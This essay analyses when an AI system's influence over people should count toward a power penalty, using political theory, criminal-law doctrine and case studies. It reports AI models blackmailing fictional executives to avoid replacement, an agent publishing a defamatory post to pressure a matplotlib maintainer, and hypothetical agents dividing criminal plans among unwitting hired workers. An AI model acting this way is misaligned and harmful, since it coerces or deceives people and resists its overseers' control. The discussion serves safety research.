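# When influence over people counts as an AI system's own power

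## An AI system that acts through people

An AI system can act directly on the world through whatever its operators have connected to it, such as a web browser, a bank account or a robot arm. It can also get people to act, by paying, deceiving or persuading them, or by giving them advice that they follow. A person whose action comes between the system and the outcome is an *intermediary*. Anyone who wants to measure or limit an AI system's power has to decide which of the intermediaries' actions count as part of that power.

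Some people who carry out an AI system's decisions add nothing of their own. When the program AlphaGo first beat a professional player of the board game Go, in 2015, it chose every move. As the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, points out in *AI and the Law* (2025), a person had to move the pieces for it. Nobody would credit that person with the win. But most people who act on what an AI system tells them contribute much more than that, which makes it harder to divide the credit between them and the system.

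Influence over people matters most for AI systems that can only send text. One tradition in AI safety, known as boxing, holds that a system with no means of acting on the world is safe, so developers should let it answer questions and do nothing else. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a worry people have had about this idea from the start, which is that the person who reads the answers acts on them, so a persuasive system can act through that person. The usual reply is that the reader is free to ignore the advice. Oberman answers that this freedom applies to a single exchange, while the share of advice a person follows can gradually rise over months of use.

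An AI system can act through people just by making a forecast. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of an AI that predicts an election and so influences the result. To avoid this problem, they suggest that a forecasting system should make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. AI systems have also used cruder methods in tests. The Law Commission describes one test in which a developer gave 16 AI models access to e-mail and sensitive information in a mock company, then told them that the company would replace them or had changed its aims. In some runs the models blackmailed fictional executives. Blackmail by e-mail works only if the victim gives in, so any power the models had in that situation depended on another party's decision.

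A limit on an AI's power can count too little or too much of its influence over people. If the limit counts only direct actions, it treats an adviser whom a whole government obeys as powerless. It also gives a system a reason to talk a clerk into making a bank transfer, since the system would be penalized only for making the transfer itself. If the limit instead counts every effect on people, a system that gives good directions to a thousand drivers is penalized for changing a thousand routes, and the penalty grows with each driver who finds the directions worth following. Such a limit would penalize an adviser least when nobody listens to it.

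### The power penalty

A *power penalty* is a term in an AI system's objective, or a rule on its conduct, that discourages it from holding or gaining power. In the simplest version, developers train the system to maximise R − λP, where R is its reward for doing the task, P is some measure of its power, and λ sets how much each unit of power lowers the total. When the system acts through people, the difficulty is deciding what to include in P.

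Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which lists "power aversion" among the unsolved problems in reducing extreme risks from AI. They want models to have an incentive to avoid power, or at least to avoid gaining more than necessary. One reason is that a system that plans towards goals has a motive to gather power whatever its goals are, because power helps with nearly all of them. The other is that some people will want to build systems that acquire power, because such systems are more useful. If such a system's aims turn out to differ from what people want, humanity could permanently lose control.

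Researchers dispute how far the first reason holds. Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, roughly, the best course of action for most possible goals tends towards states with more options open. Oberman reports Thorstad and Tarsney's objection that the theorem gets its generality from an assumed probability distribution over goals, which a designer may have no reason to accept. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but it weakens the second reason less, because that reason depends only on customers preferring capable systems.

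Hendrycks and Mazeika sketch several forms power aversion might take. One model could estimate the power of other systems and identify those acquiring more than they need. Developers could use these estimates directly in a penalty. Before a system starts a task, other models could predict what kinds of power the task requires and how much. Or developers might find a way to make a model averse to power in itself. All of these ideas rest on an older principle of safety engineering, least privilege, under which an agent should have only the permissions and power its task requires.

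Influence over people is harder to list than permissions, and the 2022 proposal has no measure for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika put highly persuasive AI under a separate hazard, eroded epistemics, and give deception its own heading too. That is a sensible way to catalogue dangers, but it leaves a gap in a penalty on power. A system that talks an official into something has arguably gained power by persuasion, and whoever defines the penalty has to decide whether that raises P.

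Measuring human power instead of the AI's own does not settle how to count influence over people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI base its decisions on how much power humans have, instead of being penalized for its own power. It lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs as a possible side effect. A successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), repeats the warning and adds in a footnote that it is debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem at all if human power grows alongside the robot's. But we can't tell whether human power has grown without knowing whether a person who acts on beliefs an AI gave them is exercising their own power or the AI's.

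An AI's influence is measured from the *default*, which is what the people concerned would have done without it. Oberman, in a formal model of advice, defines the AI's power as how far it could move the world from the human's default course. This distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so following sound advice can move the world away from the default just as following bad advice can. *Attribution* is the further step of treating what one party does as the act of another, or as part of the other's power. When a driver departs from her default by taking a turn the AI recommended, the distance alone doesn't determine whether the turn should be attributed to the AI or to her.

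### Causing an act, being to blame for it and having power over it

People easily confuse three questions about an intermediary's act: whether the AI caused it, who is to blame for it, and how much power the AI had. An example from the Law Commission shows how much the answers can differ.

A company uses an AI system to handle all its communication with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them, and investors sign. No human checks the messages before they go out, and the employees do not know what is in them.

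To decide whether conduct caused a result, lawyers usually ask first whether the result would have happened without the conduct. They then ask whether some unconnected event intervened and whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. If the investors would have refused on hearing the truth, the false statements pass the first test.

English law makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement of this sort to induce an agreement. Nobody can prosecute the AI system, and the company did not know about the statements. To prove that the company was reckless, a prosecutor would have to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which may be hard if the risk looked remote. The Law Commission concludes that there might be no criminal liability at all, even though the system's false statements induced the agreements.

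The system had power because it could get investors who trusted the company's messages to commit their money. It had this ability before it sent the first false statement, and would have had it even without sending one. Acquitting everyone involved would not reduce that power.

If the facts change a little, other combinations of the three are possible. Suppose an investor had already decided to sign and never opened the message. The false statement had no effect on him, but a human employee who had knowingly written it to win him over could still be guilty, because the offence, as the Law Commission summarises it, lies in making the statement with that intention. Or suppose a software fault garbles a message, and an investor misreads it and sells her shares. The system caused the sale, but it could not have brought about that sale, or any other, by choice.

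Of the questions about power, cause and blame, the one about power matters for a power penalty. Having caused people to act is some evidence of power, since a system that has influenced people once can probably do so again. Being to blame is weaker evidence, and it is relevant mainly because courts developed useful tests for deciding who was to blame.

### Legal tests for something that is not a legal person

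Those tests do not bind an AI system. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, lawyers normally trace the harm to a person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. According to the Law Commission, no one in England and Wales can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a person or a company to answer for it.

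The position in the United States is similar, and some state legislatures have written it into law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary critical of the trend, lists four states that have barred legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025), the Tennessee measure provides that the word "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a program or any type of machine.

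An AI system with no legal standing can still have power, because it can run a company that does have legal standing. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several US states allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. They distinguish status (whether the AI is a legal person) from attribution (whose conduct it is), and argue that existing doctrines can attribute an AI's conduct to human principals without making the AI a person.

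The tests are worth borrowing for a different purpose, and in the opposite direction. Courts have had to decide in real, contested disputes when one party's act should count as another's. Their criteria include what the intermediary knew, whether she chose freely, and how much she depended on the other party. These criteria have been tested on more hard cases than any definition an AI researcher could quickly write. They still need to be applied with care, because a court may excuse an earlier party when a later one behaved worse, and that doesn't mean the earlier party lacked power.

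### Five cases

Five invented cases test all of these criteria. In each, an AI system gets something done through a person, and it is far from obvious how much of what the person does should count as the AI's power.

In the *courier case*, an AI pays a person to deliver a parcel. The courier knows the address and the fee but not the plan that the delivery serves. He freely agreed to the job and understood it as a job, so the delivery looks like his own act, but he never agreed to the plan. Yet people hire couriers all the time, and nobody thinks this gives them worrying power over the couriers.

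In the *clerk case*, an AI gives a clerk a false reason for a payment, and she makes the payment because of it. She knows how much she is paying and to which account, and she has the authority to make the payment. She is deceived only about the reason for it. If a phone call would have exposed the lie, one has to decide whether her failure to call makes the payment any less attributable to the AI.

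In the *patient case*, nobody does anything wrong. A patient asks an AI for medical advice, gets accurate advice that they could check, and follows it. The advice may well have changed what the patient did, so any measure that uses the default as its baseline will count this as influence, even though the patient asked for this help. But a rule that ignores the case altogether is also flawed, because the patient may not have checked the advice, and their response to accurate advice doesn't show what they would do with inaccurate advice.

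In the *follower case*, a person who knows and shares an AI's aims campaigns for them without deception, payment or dependence. By most ordinary standards, the campaigning is entirely the follower's own. But a political leader's power comes largely from people who do what the leader wants because they believe in it, and it would be odd to say that a leader with a million such followers has no more power than one with none.

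In the last case, the *minister case*, a government minister comes, over a year, to sign whatever an AI recommends, though every recommendation so far has been sound. Oberman describes a more everyday version, in which a driver starts by asking an assistant for directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that AI systems' influence could grow if users come to rely on them more for advice. The minister case is hard because no single signature looks like a transfer of power and none of the decisions has been bad. The minister might well sign an unsound recommendation too, but that has not yet been tested.

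## What it means to have power through other people

Political theorists have long argued about the meaning of power, and many of their hardest cases involve someone who gets results through other people. Their answers help to decide what P, the measure of an AI system's power in a power penalty, should include.

### Power to and power over

*Power to* is the ability to bring something about, such as a surgeon's ability to remove an appendix. *Power over* is a relation in which one party can affect what another does or how the other's life goes, as a prison governor can with prisoners. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls these "outcome" and "social" power, as Pansardi notes in a review essay on his work. An AI system that runs a robot arm may have plenty of power to do things without having power over anybody. But when a system acts through people, its power to do things usually depends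 on its power over someone. The AI in the clerk case can get a payment made only because it can get the clerk to make it.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, describes three ways to exercise power over a person. In his example, Alice wants Bob to share a rival firm's secrets. She could harm him directly by breaking his arm. She could threaten to have it broken unless he talks, which takes away his option of staying silent unharmed. Or she could change his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that society would benefit if he revealed the secrets. The third way doesn't require lies or threats. So on Lazar's account, giving someone good evidence can be an exercise of power over them, and the AI in the patient case has some power over the patient.

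The amount of power depends on how large and robust the effects are, how much of a person's life they cover, and how many people are subject to them. The AI in the courier case influences one delivery, while the AI in the minister case influences every matter that reaches the minister. Lazar adds that tiny effects can accumulate. A system that shifted each voter by a fraction of a per cent would have very little power over any one of them, but it could decide an election in an evenly divided country.

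Lazar also asks when the power belongs to the AI system itself rather than to the people who built or run it. A system that only applies rules its designers wrote is probably just a tool for their power. But a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users.

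The condition about control makes sense for deciding who holds power today, but it is a poor guide to what a power penalty should measure. If a developer can still switch off a system that a hundred ministers obey, the power may belong to the developer under Lazar's conditions. The developer would still want to know how much influence the system has, because the system would hold that much power if the developer lost control of it.

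### What people would otherwise have done

The best-known definition of power over others comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which starts from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things B would otherwise not do. The sociologist Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes alongside Dahl's, describes power as the chance to realize one's will even when others resist. Dahl's definition doesn't mention resistance, so it suits the clerk case, where the clerk makes the payment willingly because of something she falsely believes.

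In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes objected that political scientists who studied power by looking for open disagreements would miss its most effective form. If A can shape what B wants, B will do what A wants without any conflict for a researcher to observe. This kind of power is hard to detect, because people who agree with their rulers may have been misled or may simply agree. Lukes appealed to people's real interests to tell the difference. Critics replied that observers who claim to know other people's real interests may just be imposing their own values.

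Part of this problem is easier with AI systems. Researchers can give some people access to a system, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups come to want. That would show whether the system had changed people's wants, and nobody would have to decide which wants were the real ones.

Lukes's objection applies more to how researchers used Dahl's definition than to the definition itself, which doesn't require conflict. If an AI has changed what a minister wants over the past year, he now does things he would not otherwise do, as long as "otherwise" means without the AI's influence over that whole year. If it means only without this morning's recommendation, the change in his wants is already part of the default and isn't measured. A measure that resets the default every day will therefore miss any influence that builds up slowly.

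### Power that nobody uses

Dahl's definition concerns what A *can* get B to do, so it allows for power that A never uses. Parietti, in *On the Concept of Power*, calls power "the modal concept of politics", meaning that it concerns what is possible as well as what actually happens. Peter Morriss warned against two mistakes in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). The "exercise fallacy" is to confuse a power with its use, as if a sports car lost its top speed when parked. The "vehicle fallacy" is to confuse a power with whatever provides it. Someone who measured an AI's power only by listing its permissions and bank balances would commit the vehicle fallacy and miss its influence over a minister.

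The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a more exact account of this capacity in "Toward a Theory of Social Power" (1972). Roughly, someone has power over an issue if they would get whichever of two opposite outcomes they wanted. Wanting one outcome and getting it isn't enough. An adviser who recommends a tax cut that the minister then approves has shown power over the tax only if the minister would also have dropped the cut if the adviser had recommended that.

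In the minister case, the AI's power looks small if one counts its exercise and large if one counts its capacity. Suppose the minister signs 200 recommendations in a year and would have made the same decision unaided in 180 of them. The AI then changed 20 decisions. But suppose he would also have signed the opposite recommendation in 190 of the 200 cases. Then the AI could have determined 190 of his decisions. This gap may widen over time, because the more often the AI's advice matches the minister's own judgment, the fewer decisions it changes and the more likely he is to stop checking.

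Capacity is harder to observe than exercise because it involves hypothetical decisions. One way to estimate it is to occasionally give the minister an unsound recommendation and see whether the minister signs it, with a safeguard to stop the decision from taking effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags.

Philip Pettit thinks unused power can matter morally as well. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes *domination* as exposure to someone who can interfere in your choices at will, without having to consider your interests. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop him at any time.

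As with the kind master, nothing bad has happened yet in the minister case. But the minister can stop taking the AI's advice, and offering advice is not normally interference in Pettit's sense. He comes closer to being dominated if he has dismissed his staff and forgotten how to do the work himself. The country's citizens may be in a worse position than he is, because they have to live with his decisions, and if he signs whatever the AI recommends, nobody they elected really controls those decisions. This is a reason to worry about the AI's capacity, but it doesn't make the capacity any larger, so it helps to measure power separately from judging whether anyone can check it.

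### Power and luck

Someone who gets what they want because other people already want it has no power over those people. Brian Barry developed this point in his 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?", which separates how often people get the result they want from how much their own efforts contribute to it. If a bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing without a lobbyist's help and a 95 per cent chance with it, the lobbyist will usually be on the winning side but will owe that mostly to luck. A familiar example in political science is the legislator who correctly guesses how each vote will go and votes that way, so that he always wins without having any influence.

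An AI adviser could build up the same kind of record by predicting what a minister already intends to do and recommending it. A power penalty that counted how often people did what the AI recommended would badly overestimate the AI's power.

Dowding extended the idea to whole groups. Companies may get a tax cut because the unions that would have opposed it fail to organise. If this happens predictably because of how the society works, Dowding calls it "systematic luck" and says it need not involve power. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) object that calling this luck explains nothing and depoliticises the outcome. They also think Dowding's account relies on too narrow an idea of power, which requires the powerful to intervene deliberately.

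Barry thought Dowding's restrictions went too far. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, he had argued that the reasons people give for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would also show that voters have no power over governments and that consumers have none over producers. After Dowding criticised that article, Barry (2003) replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that only arbitrary limits on the concept of power could support such denials.

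Lukes and Haglund are right that power doesn't always require an intervention. Suppose the minister's staff know what kinds of proposals the AI tends to reject, so they stop drafting them. The AI has done nothing to block those proposals, but its preferences are the reason they don't get written. The AI still has power under Goldman's test, because the staff would have drafted different proposals if its preferences had been different. The test doesn't require the AI to intervene or to intend this effect.

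An AI system has power over a follower if he would keep campaigning for it after it changed its aims, even if he is sincere and nobody pays him. If he campaigns only because he already held those aims, and would leave if they changed, the AI benefits from his support but doesn't have power over him. Most political leaders have both kinds of follower, and may not find out how many of each until they change a position.

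### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A real campaign from 2025 is harder to classify. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

GPT-4o's users liked it and wanted to keep it, which easily explains their protests without supposing that GPT-4o was trying to cause them. If the model had any aim of staying available, the campaign served that aim by luck. GPT-4o did influence its users in a weak sense, since they wouldn't have campaigned for it if it had never existed. But a café whose customers campaign to save it influences them in the same sense, and nobody thinks the café has power over them.

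The comparison with a café is limited because GPT-4o had talked with these people, in some cases for hours a day, and the conversations helped produce the attachment that led them to protest. Barry's idea of luck applies most easily when other people already want the result, but these users did not want GPT-4o before they used it. Lukes would probably regard their attachment as a possible effect of power.

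The campaign doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have directed that attachment. If, with different instructions, it could have persuaded the same users to accept its retirement calmly or to campaign for a political candidate, it had considerable power over them that it never used. The protests make this more plausible, since people often listen to someone they are fond of. But they don't measure that power, because a person can be very fond of a chatbot and still ignore its views on politics.

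OpenAI's power is easier to establish. It removed the model, brought it back and finally retired it, each time changing the options open to users, which is one of Lazar's three kinds of power. It had also trained the model whose manner users liked. But it didn't, in any useful sense, get them to campaign, since they were campaigning against its decision.

The users had some power too. The reversal in August 2025, which no single subscriber could have brought about, fits Barry's claim that consumers collectively have power over producers. The retirement in 2026 suggests that their power had limits. GPT-4o had none of this power unless it could influence what the users demanded.

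### The attack on a software maintainer

An AI system can also try to influence someone and fail. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes being the target of one such attempt. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project requires a human who understands the changes to take part in any new contribution. In February 2026, he closed a request to change the code because it came from an AI agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun.

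The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The post included some invented details. Shambaugh took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

The technology site OSNews reports that the pressure did not change Shambaugh's mind. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explains that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on particular machines to be worth the effort, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

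Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. This is one person's rough estimate, and people who leave comments are not a fair sample of readers. Still, it suggests that the agent could persuade some strangers, though it could not persuade the person who had closed its request.

The attack did get Shambaugh to do things he would not otherwise have done, such as writing four posts about it. Read literally, Dahl's definition might count this as power over him. That would be odd, because the agent made a large difference to his behaviour but could not steer it. His posts warned the public about agents like this one, and he asked its operator to shut it down.

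One failure does not show that such an attack would fail against everyone. The original account, which also appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), ends with Shambaugh's view that the attack was ineffectual against him but would work today on "the right person". This prediction is reasonable because a person with a secret to hide or a job at risk might well have given in. An AI's power over people therefore has to be estimated for particular people and requests.

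It is also uncertain whose attempt this was. In the fourth post, Shambaugh reports that the operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, including "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set out the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh can't verify the operator's story. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

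If the operator directed the agent, Lazar's account would treat it as a tool. If the agent acted alone, its status is less clear, because the operator could have shut it down but left it running for six more days. The difference matters less to a developer who wants to measure what the agent can do to people, because the post would have had the same effect on its readers in either case.

### Conditions for power through others

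An account of power through other people should therefore require, first, a *difference from the default*, meaning that the AI can do something that would lead a person to act differently than they would without its influence. This excludes the adviser who only predicts what the minister will do. The comparison has to start early enough to capture slow changes in what people want, or the account will miss the kind of power that concerned Lukes.

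The influence must also be *reliable*. An AI that once talked a clerk into making a payment, on a day when she was tired and her manager was away, may not be able to do it again. But influence that is unreliable over any one person can still reliably produce a result. A lie that works on one clerk in a hundred gives an AI little power over any particular clerk, but if the AI can send it to ten thousand clerks, it is almost certain to get a payment from somebody.

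Finally, the outcome must *vary with the AI's aim*, meaning whatever the system's training and instructions direct it towards. A system can have an aim in this sense without having wishes or feelings. In principle, developers can test this condition by changing the instructions and seeing whether people's actions change to match. A later section covers mathematical versions of this test. The condition excludes Shambaugh's four posts, and it excludes the GPT-4o campaign unless the model could have turned its users towards some other goal.

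A patient who would reject bad advice gives an AI much less power than one who would follow anything it recommended, even if both follow the same good advice today. But the conditions don't always distinguish between the ways an AI can gain power over people. The courier and the clerk might satisfy them equally well, although the AI paid one and lied to the other.

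## Acting through an innocent agent

The courier doesn't know what plan the parcel serves, and the clerk believes a false reason for the payment. Criminal courts have dealt with such people for centuries, because poisoners and smugglers have often let somebody else do the dangerous part. Lawyers call someone an *innocent agent* if another person uses them to commit an offence and they lack the knowledge or capacity to be guilty of it. "Agent" here means the human who acts, not an AI agent.

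### What the doctrine requires

Most serious offences combine a prohibited act with a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill. Sometimes a planner has the guilty mind and an intermediary does the act. The law then treats the planner as if he had committed the offence himself, if he caused the intermediary to act and she lacked the knowledge or capacity to be guilty. A very young child lacks the capacity, but an adult intermediary more often lacks the knowledge, as when a secretary posts a letter without knowing that it contains a forged cheque. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who compared the intermediary to a puppet. An intermediary who knows the facts and chooses to act anyway is usually guilty herself, and the planner is her accomplice.

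American law codifies the rule. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, makes a person accountable for another's conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" and has the state of mind that the offence requires. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if he or another person performed it directly. The federal statute doesn't require the intermediary to be innocent, so a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant caused and intended, but not what the intermediary knew.

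### Three English cases

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother wanted her baby son dead. She gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and told her to give him some every night, saying it would do him good. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a student brief that describes this case under the wrong name, says the nurse decided not to give it because she thought the baby needed no medicine. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, the nurse left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held that the mother had caused her son's death. The child who gave the dose was innocent both because of his age and because he didn't know what was in the bottle.

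The mother had not planned for that child to find the bottle and could not have relied on it. Her plan failed when the nurse put the bottle aside. A court could overlook this because she meant to kill the baby and her poison did kill him, but a measure of power has to account for it, because she would probably have failed if she had tried the same thing again. She had some power over the nurse, who might have obeyed her, and almost none over the child who did what she wanted.

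*Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s, is a harder case. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife and gave her a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their small daughter. Saunders objected mildly but let the girl eat it rather than give himself away, and she died. His wife was innocent because she didn't know the apple was poisoned. The judges held Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter.

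Alexander Archer had advised Saunders to use poison, so the judges also had to decide whether Archer was an accessory to the girl's murder. They held that he was not. As the lawyer Edmund Plowden reported the case, Archer had agreed to the killing of the wife, and the daughter's death was a separate matter. Later writers usually stress that Saunders was in the room. He could have taken the apple away, so the girl died because of a new decision in which Archer had no part. If Saunders had been out of the house, Archer's defence would have been weaker.

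The result for Archer also makes sense as a judgment about power. Saunders controlled whether his daughter ate the apple, but Archer had no way to affect who ate it once he had given his advice.

The Court of Appeal decided the third case, *R v Cogan and Leak*, in 1975 (reported in 1976). Leak forced his wife to have sex with his friend Cogan, who had been drinking and believed that she consented. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. It also found that Cogan's belief was genuine but unreasonable. Shortly before the appeal, the House of Lords had ruled in *DPP v Morgan* that a genuine belief in consent was a defence to rape even if unreasonable. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction.

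Krook wrongly states that Cogan was not charged. A footnote from the *Journal of Criminal Law*, reproduced on vLex, attributes his acquittal to the test in *Morgan*, and ICLR's summary of *R v Cogan* also describes him as innocent because of his belief.

In *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the court upheld Leak's conviction. Leak knew that his wife did not consent, and the judges thought it irrelevant that Cogan did not know. They said Leak "was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

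Parliament changed the rule in 2003 to require that a belief in consent be reasonable. On the same facts today, Cogan would probably be guilty and so not an innocent agent, but Leak's control over what happened would be the same. Whether an intermediary is innocent depends partly on how much care the law expects of people, and that standard can change without affecting who controlled the outcome.

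### Acts that nobody can do through someone else

The main objection to the doctrine is that some offences can't sensibly be described as committed through another person. Suppose a trickster persuades a married man that his divorce is final, and the man marries again. The trickster has caused a bigamous wedding, but he hasn't married anyone. Similarly, a sober person who carries an unconscious drunk into the street has not been drunk in public. The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish called such offences "nonproxyable" in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985). *Cogan and Leak* raised the same difficulty, because English law at the time did not recognise that a husband could rape his wife. If Cogan's act had counted as Leak's, Leak might have had a defence.

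One reply is that someone can be legally responsible for bringing about a wrong without being treated as the person who performed it. Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting, and ICLR notes that the practitioners' manual *Blackstone's Criminal Practice* discusses the case under the liability of accessories where the principal has a complete defence. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1951 by adding the words "or another" to the federal statute. These words cover a defendant who could not have committed the offence personally. For example, if only a bank officer can be guilty of making a false entry, they cover an outsider who gets an unsuspecting officer to make it. This reply works, but anyone who gives it must accept that the image of the puppet doesn't fit every crime.

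Acts that only certain people can perform are some of the most important in measuring power. An AI system can't vote, give evidence under oath or sign a bill into law, but if it can get people to do these things, it can bring about outcomes it otherwise couldn't. The clerk is likewise useful to the AI because she has the authority to make the payment and the AI does not.

### Dividing a plan among strangers

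Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that AI agents could use innocent agents on a large scale. An AI agent with access to a payment card can hire people through online labour platforms. It can divide a criminal plan into legal, harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different person, so that no worker knows enough to be guilty. Under the doctrine, whoever organised the plan would normally be responsible, but here the organiser is software, which cannot be guilty. If the AI's user asked only for something lawful, there may be no guilty person. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to make lots of money and returns weeks later to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme.

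Krook considers the criminal liability of four parties (the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker) in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 combinations, Krook finds clear liability in one, where a user deliberately gets an AI agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. In the other nine, the party is not liable. These figures make the gap in criminal liability look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which no court could convict, and the user may still be guilty when the AI is not liable. Krook's argument is strongest for cases like the pyramid scheme, where nobody involved has a guilty mind.

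The same doctrine can also put the AI in the innocent role. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) draw on it to trace an AI system's acts back to the people who built or used it. They propose that courts treat observable features of the system as evidence about those people, with its pursuit of goals standing in for their intent and its predictions for their foresight. An AI agent could even be an innocent agent and act through innocent agents at the same time, if a criminal instructs it and it then hires unknowing workers.

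Dividing a harmful plan among several people removes a check on it. Someone who knows the whole plan may report it or refuse to take part, but people who each see only one harmless piece have no reason to do either. A measure that scored each task separately would miss the plan, because each task is minor on its own.

But ordinary businesses also divide work this way, and a plan that depends on several strangers can easily fail. If five people must each do their part, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the plan succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. Hiring two people for each task would raise that to about 82 per cent, but it would also cost twice as much and give more people a chance to become suspicious.

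### What people have found on RentAHuman

Krook's main example of a suitable platform is RentAHuman, a website that began advertising human labour to AI agents in February 2026. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reports that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo created the site and that it claimed more than 81,000 registered workers but only about 80 active AI agents. One early listing, similar to the courier case, was for someone to pick up a registered package from a post office, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which described the site as probably a gimmick. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile doesn't show that anyone has hired the person.

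In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Software had posted 99 of them, either with an API key, which lets a program use the site directly, or through a standard connection between AI systems and outside tools. An AI didn't necessarily decide to post them, since a person can write a program that posts jobs. Some of the posting looks automatic, though. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, and another operation told workers to phone an organisation and send the results to an address that only the poster's computer could reach.

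One listing in this study was for delivering an item to a named place in Barcelona at an exact time. It is probably the one Krook quotes, in which an AI agent asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David". The delivery was harmless, and David presumably knew about it.

The job listings received a median of 29 applications each, but few applicants seem to have been hired. Although the study's hiring figures are inconsistent, its breakdown by type of poster shows that requesters had filled only 0.8 per cent of the places on offer. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no place filled.

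A larger study had similar limits. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 job listings from 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Only 72 labelled the requester as an agent or bot, and those came from just 20 displayed names. The labels come from users or the platform, so they don't prove that an AI was in control. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings. About 37 per cent asked for photographs as proof that the worker had done the job. Such proof would help an AI agent that has no other way to check the work, and would make the agent's influence over workers more reliable.

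There is good evidence that software posts jobs for people and that people apply for them, but neither study reports an AI agent planning a crime and dividing it among unknowing workers. Help Net Security's headline, *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, goes well beyond this evidence. AI agents that can post a job and pay for it could probably attempt what Krook describes, but how often they would try or succeed is conjecture.

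### The courier and the clerk

If the AI in the courier case were a human criminal and the parcel contained something illegal, the courier would clearly be an innocent agent, and the law would treat the delivery as the sender's act. If the parcel contained a birthday present, there would be no offence and the doctrine would not apply. Yet the courier knows equally little in both cases, and the AI can get him to deliver the parcel just as easily.

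The doctrine is useful for measuring power because it takes into account what the intermediary does not know. The courier decides whether to deliver a parcel to an address for a fee. He can't choose between plans he knows nothing about, so the AI decides what the delivery will help to bring about.

We can estimate how much the courier's ignorance adds to the AI's power by counting the plans he would refuse to help with if he knew about them. Suppose the parcel could serve any of 100 plans, and an informed courier would refuse to help with 30 of them. An uninformed courier would deliver it for all 100, so his ignorance lets the AI carry out 30 more plans, the ones he would most want to stop. The AI could get his help with the other 70 just by paying him, even if he knew what they were.

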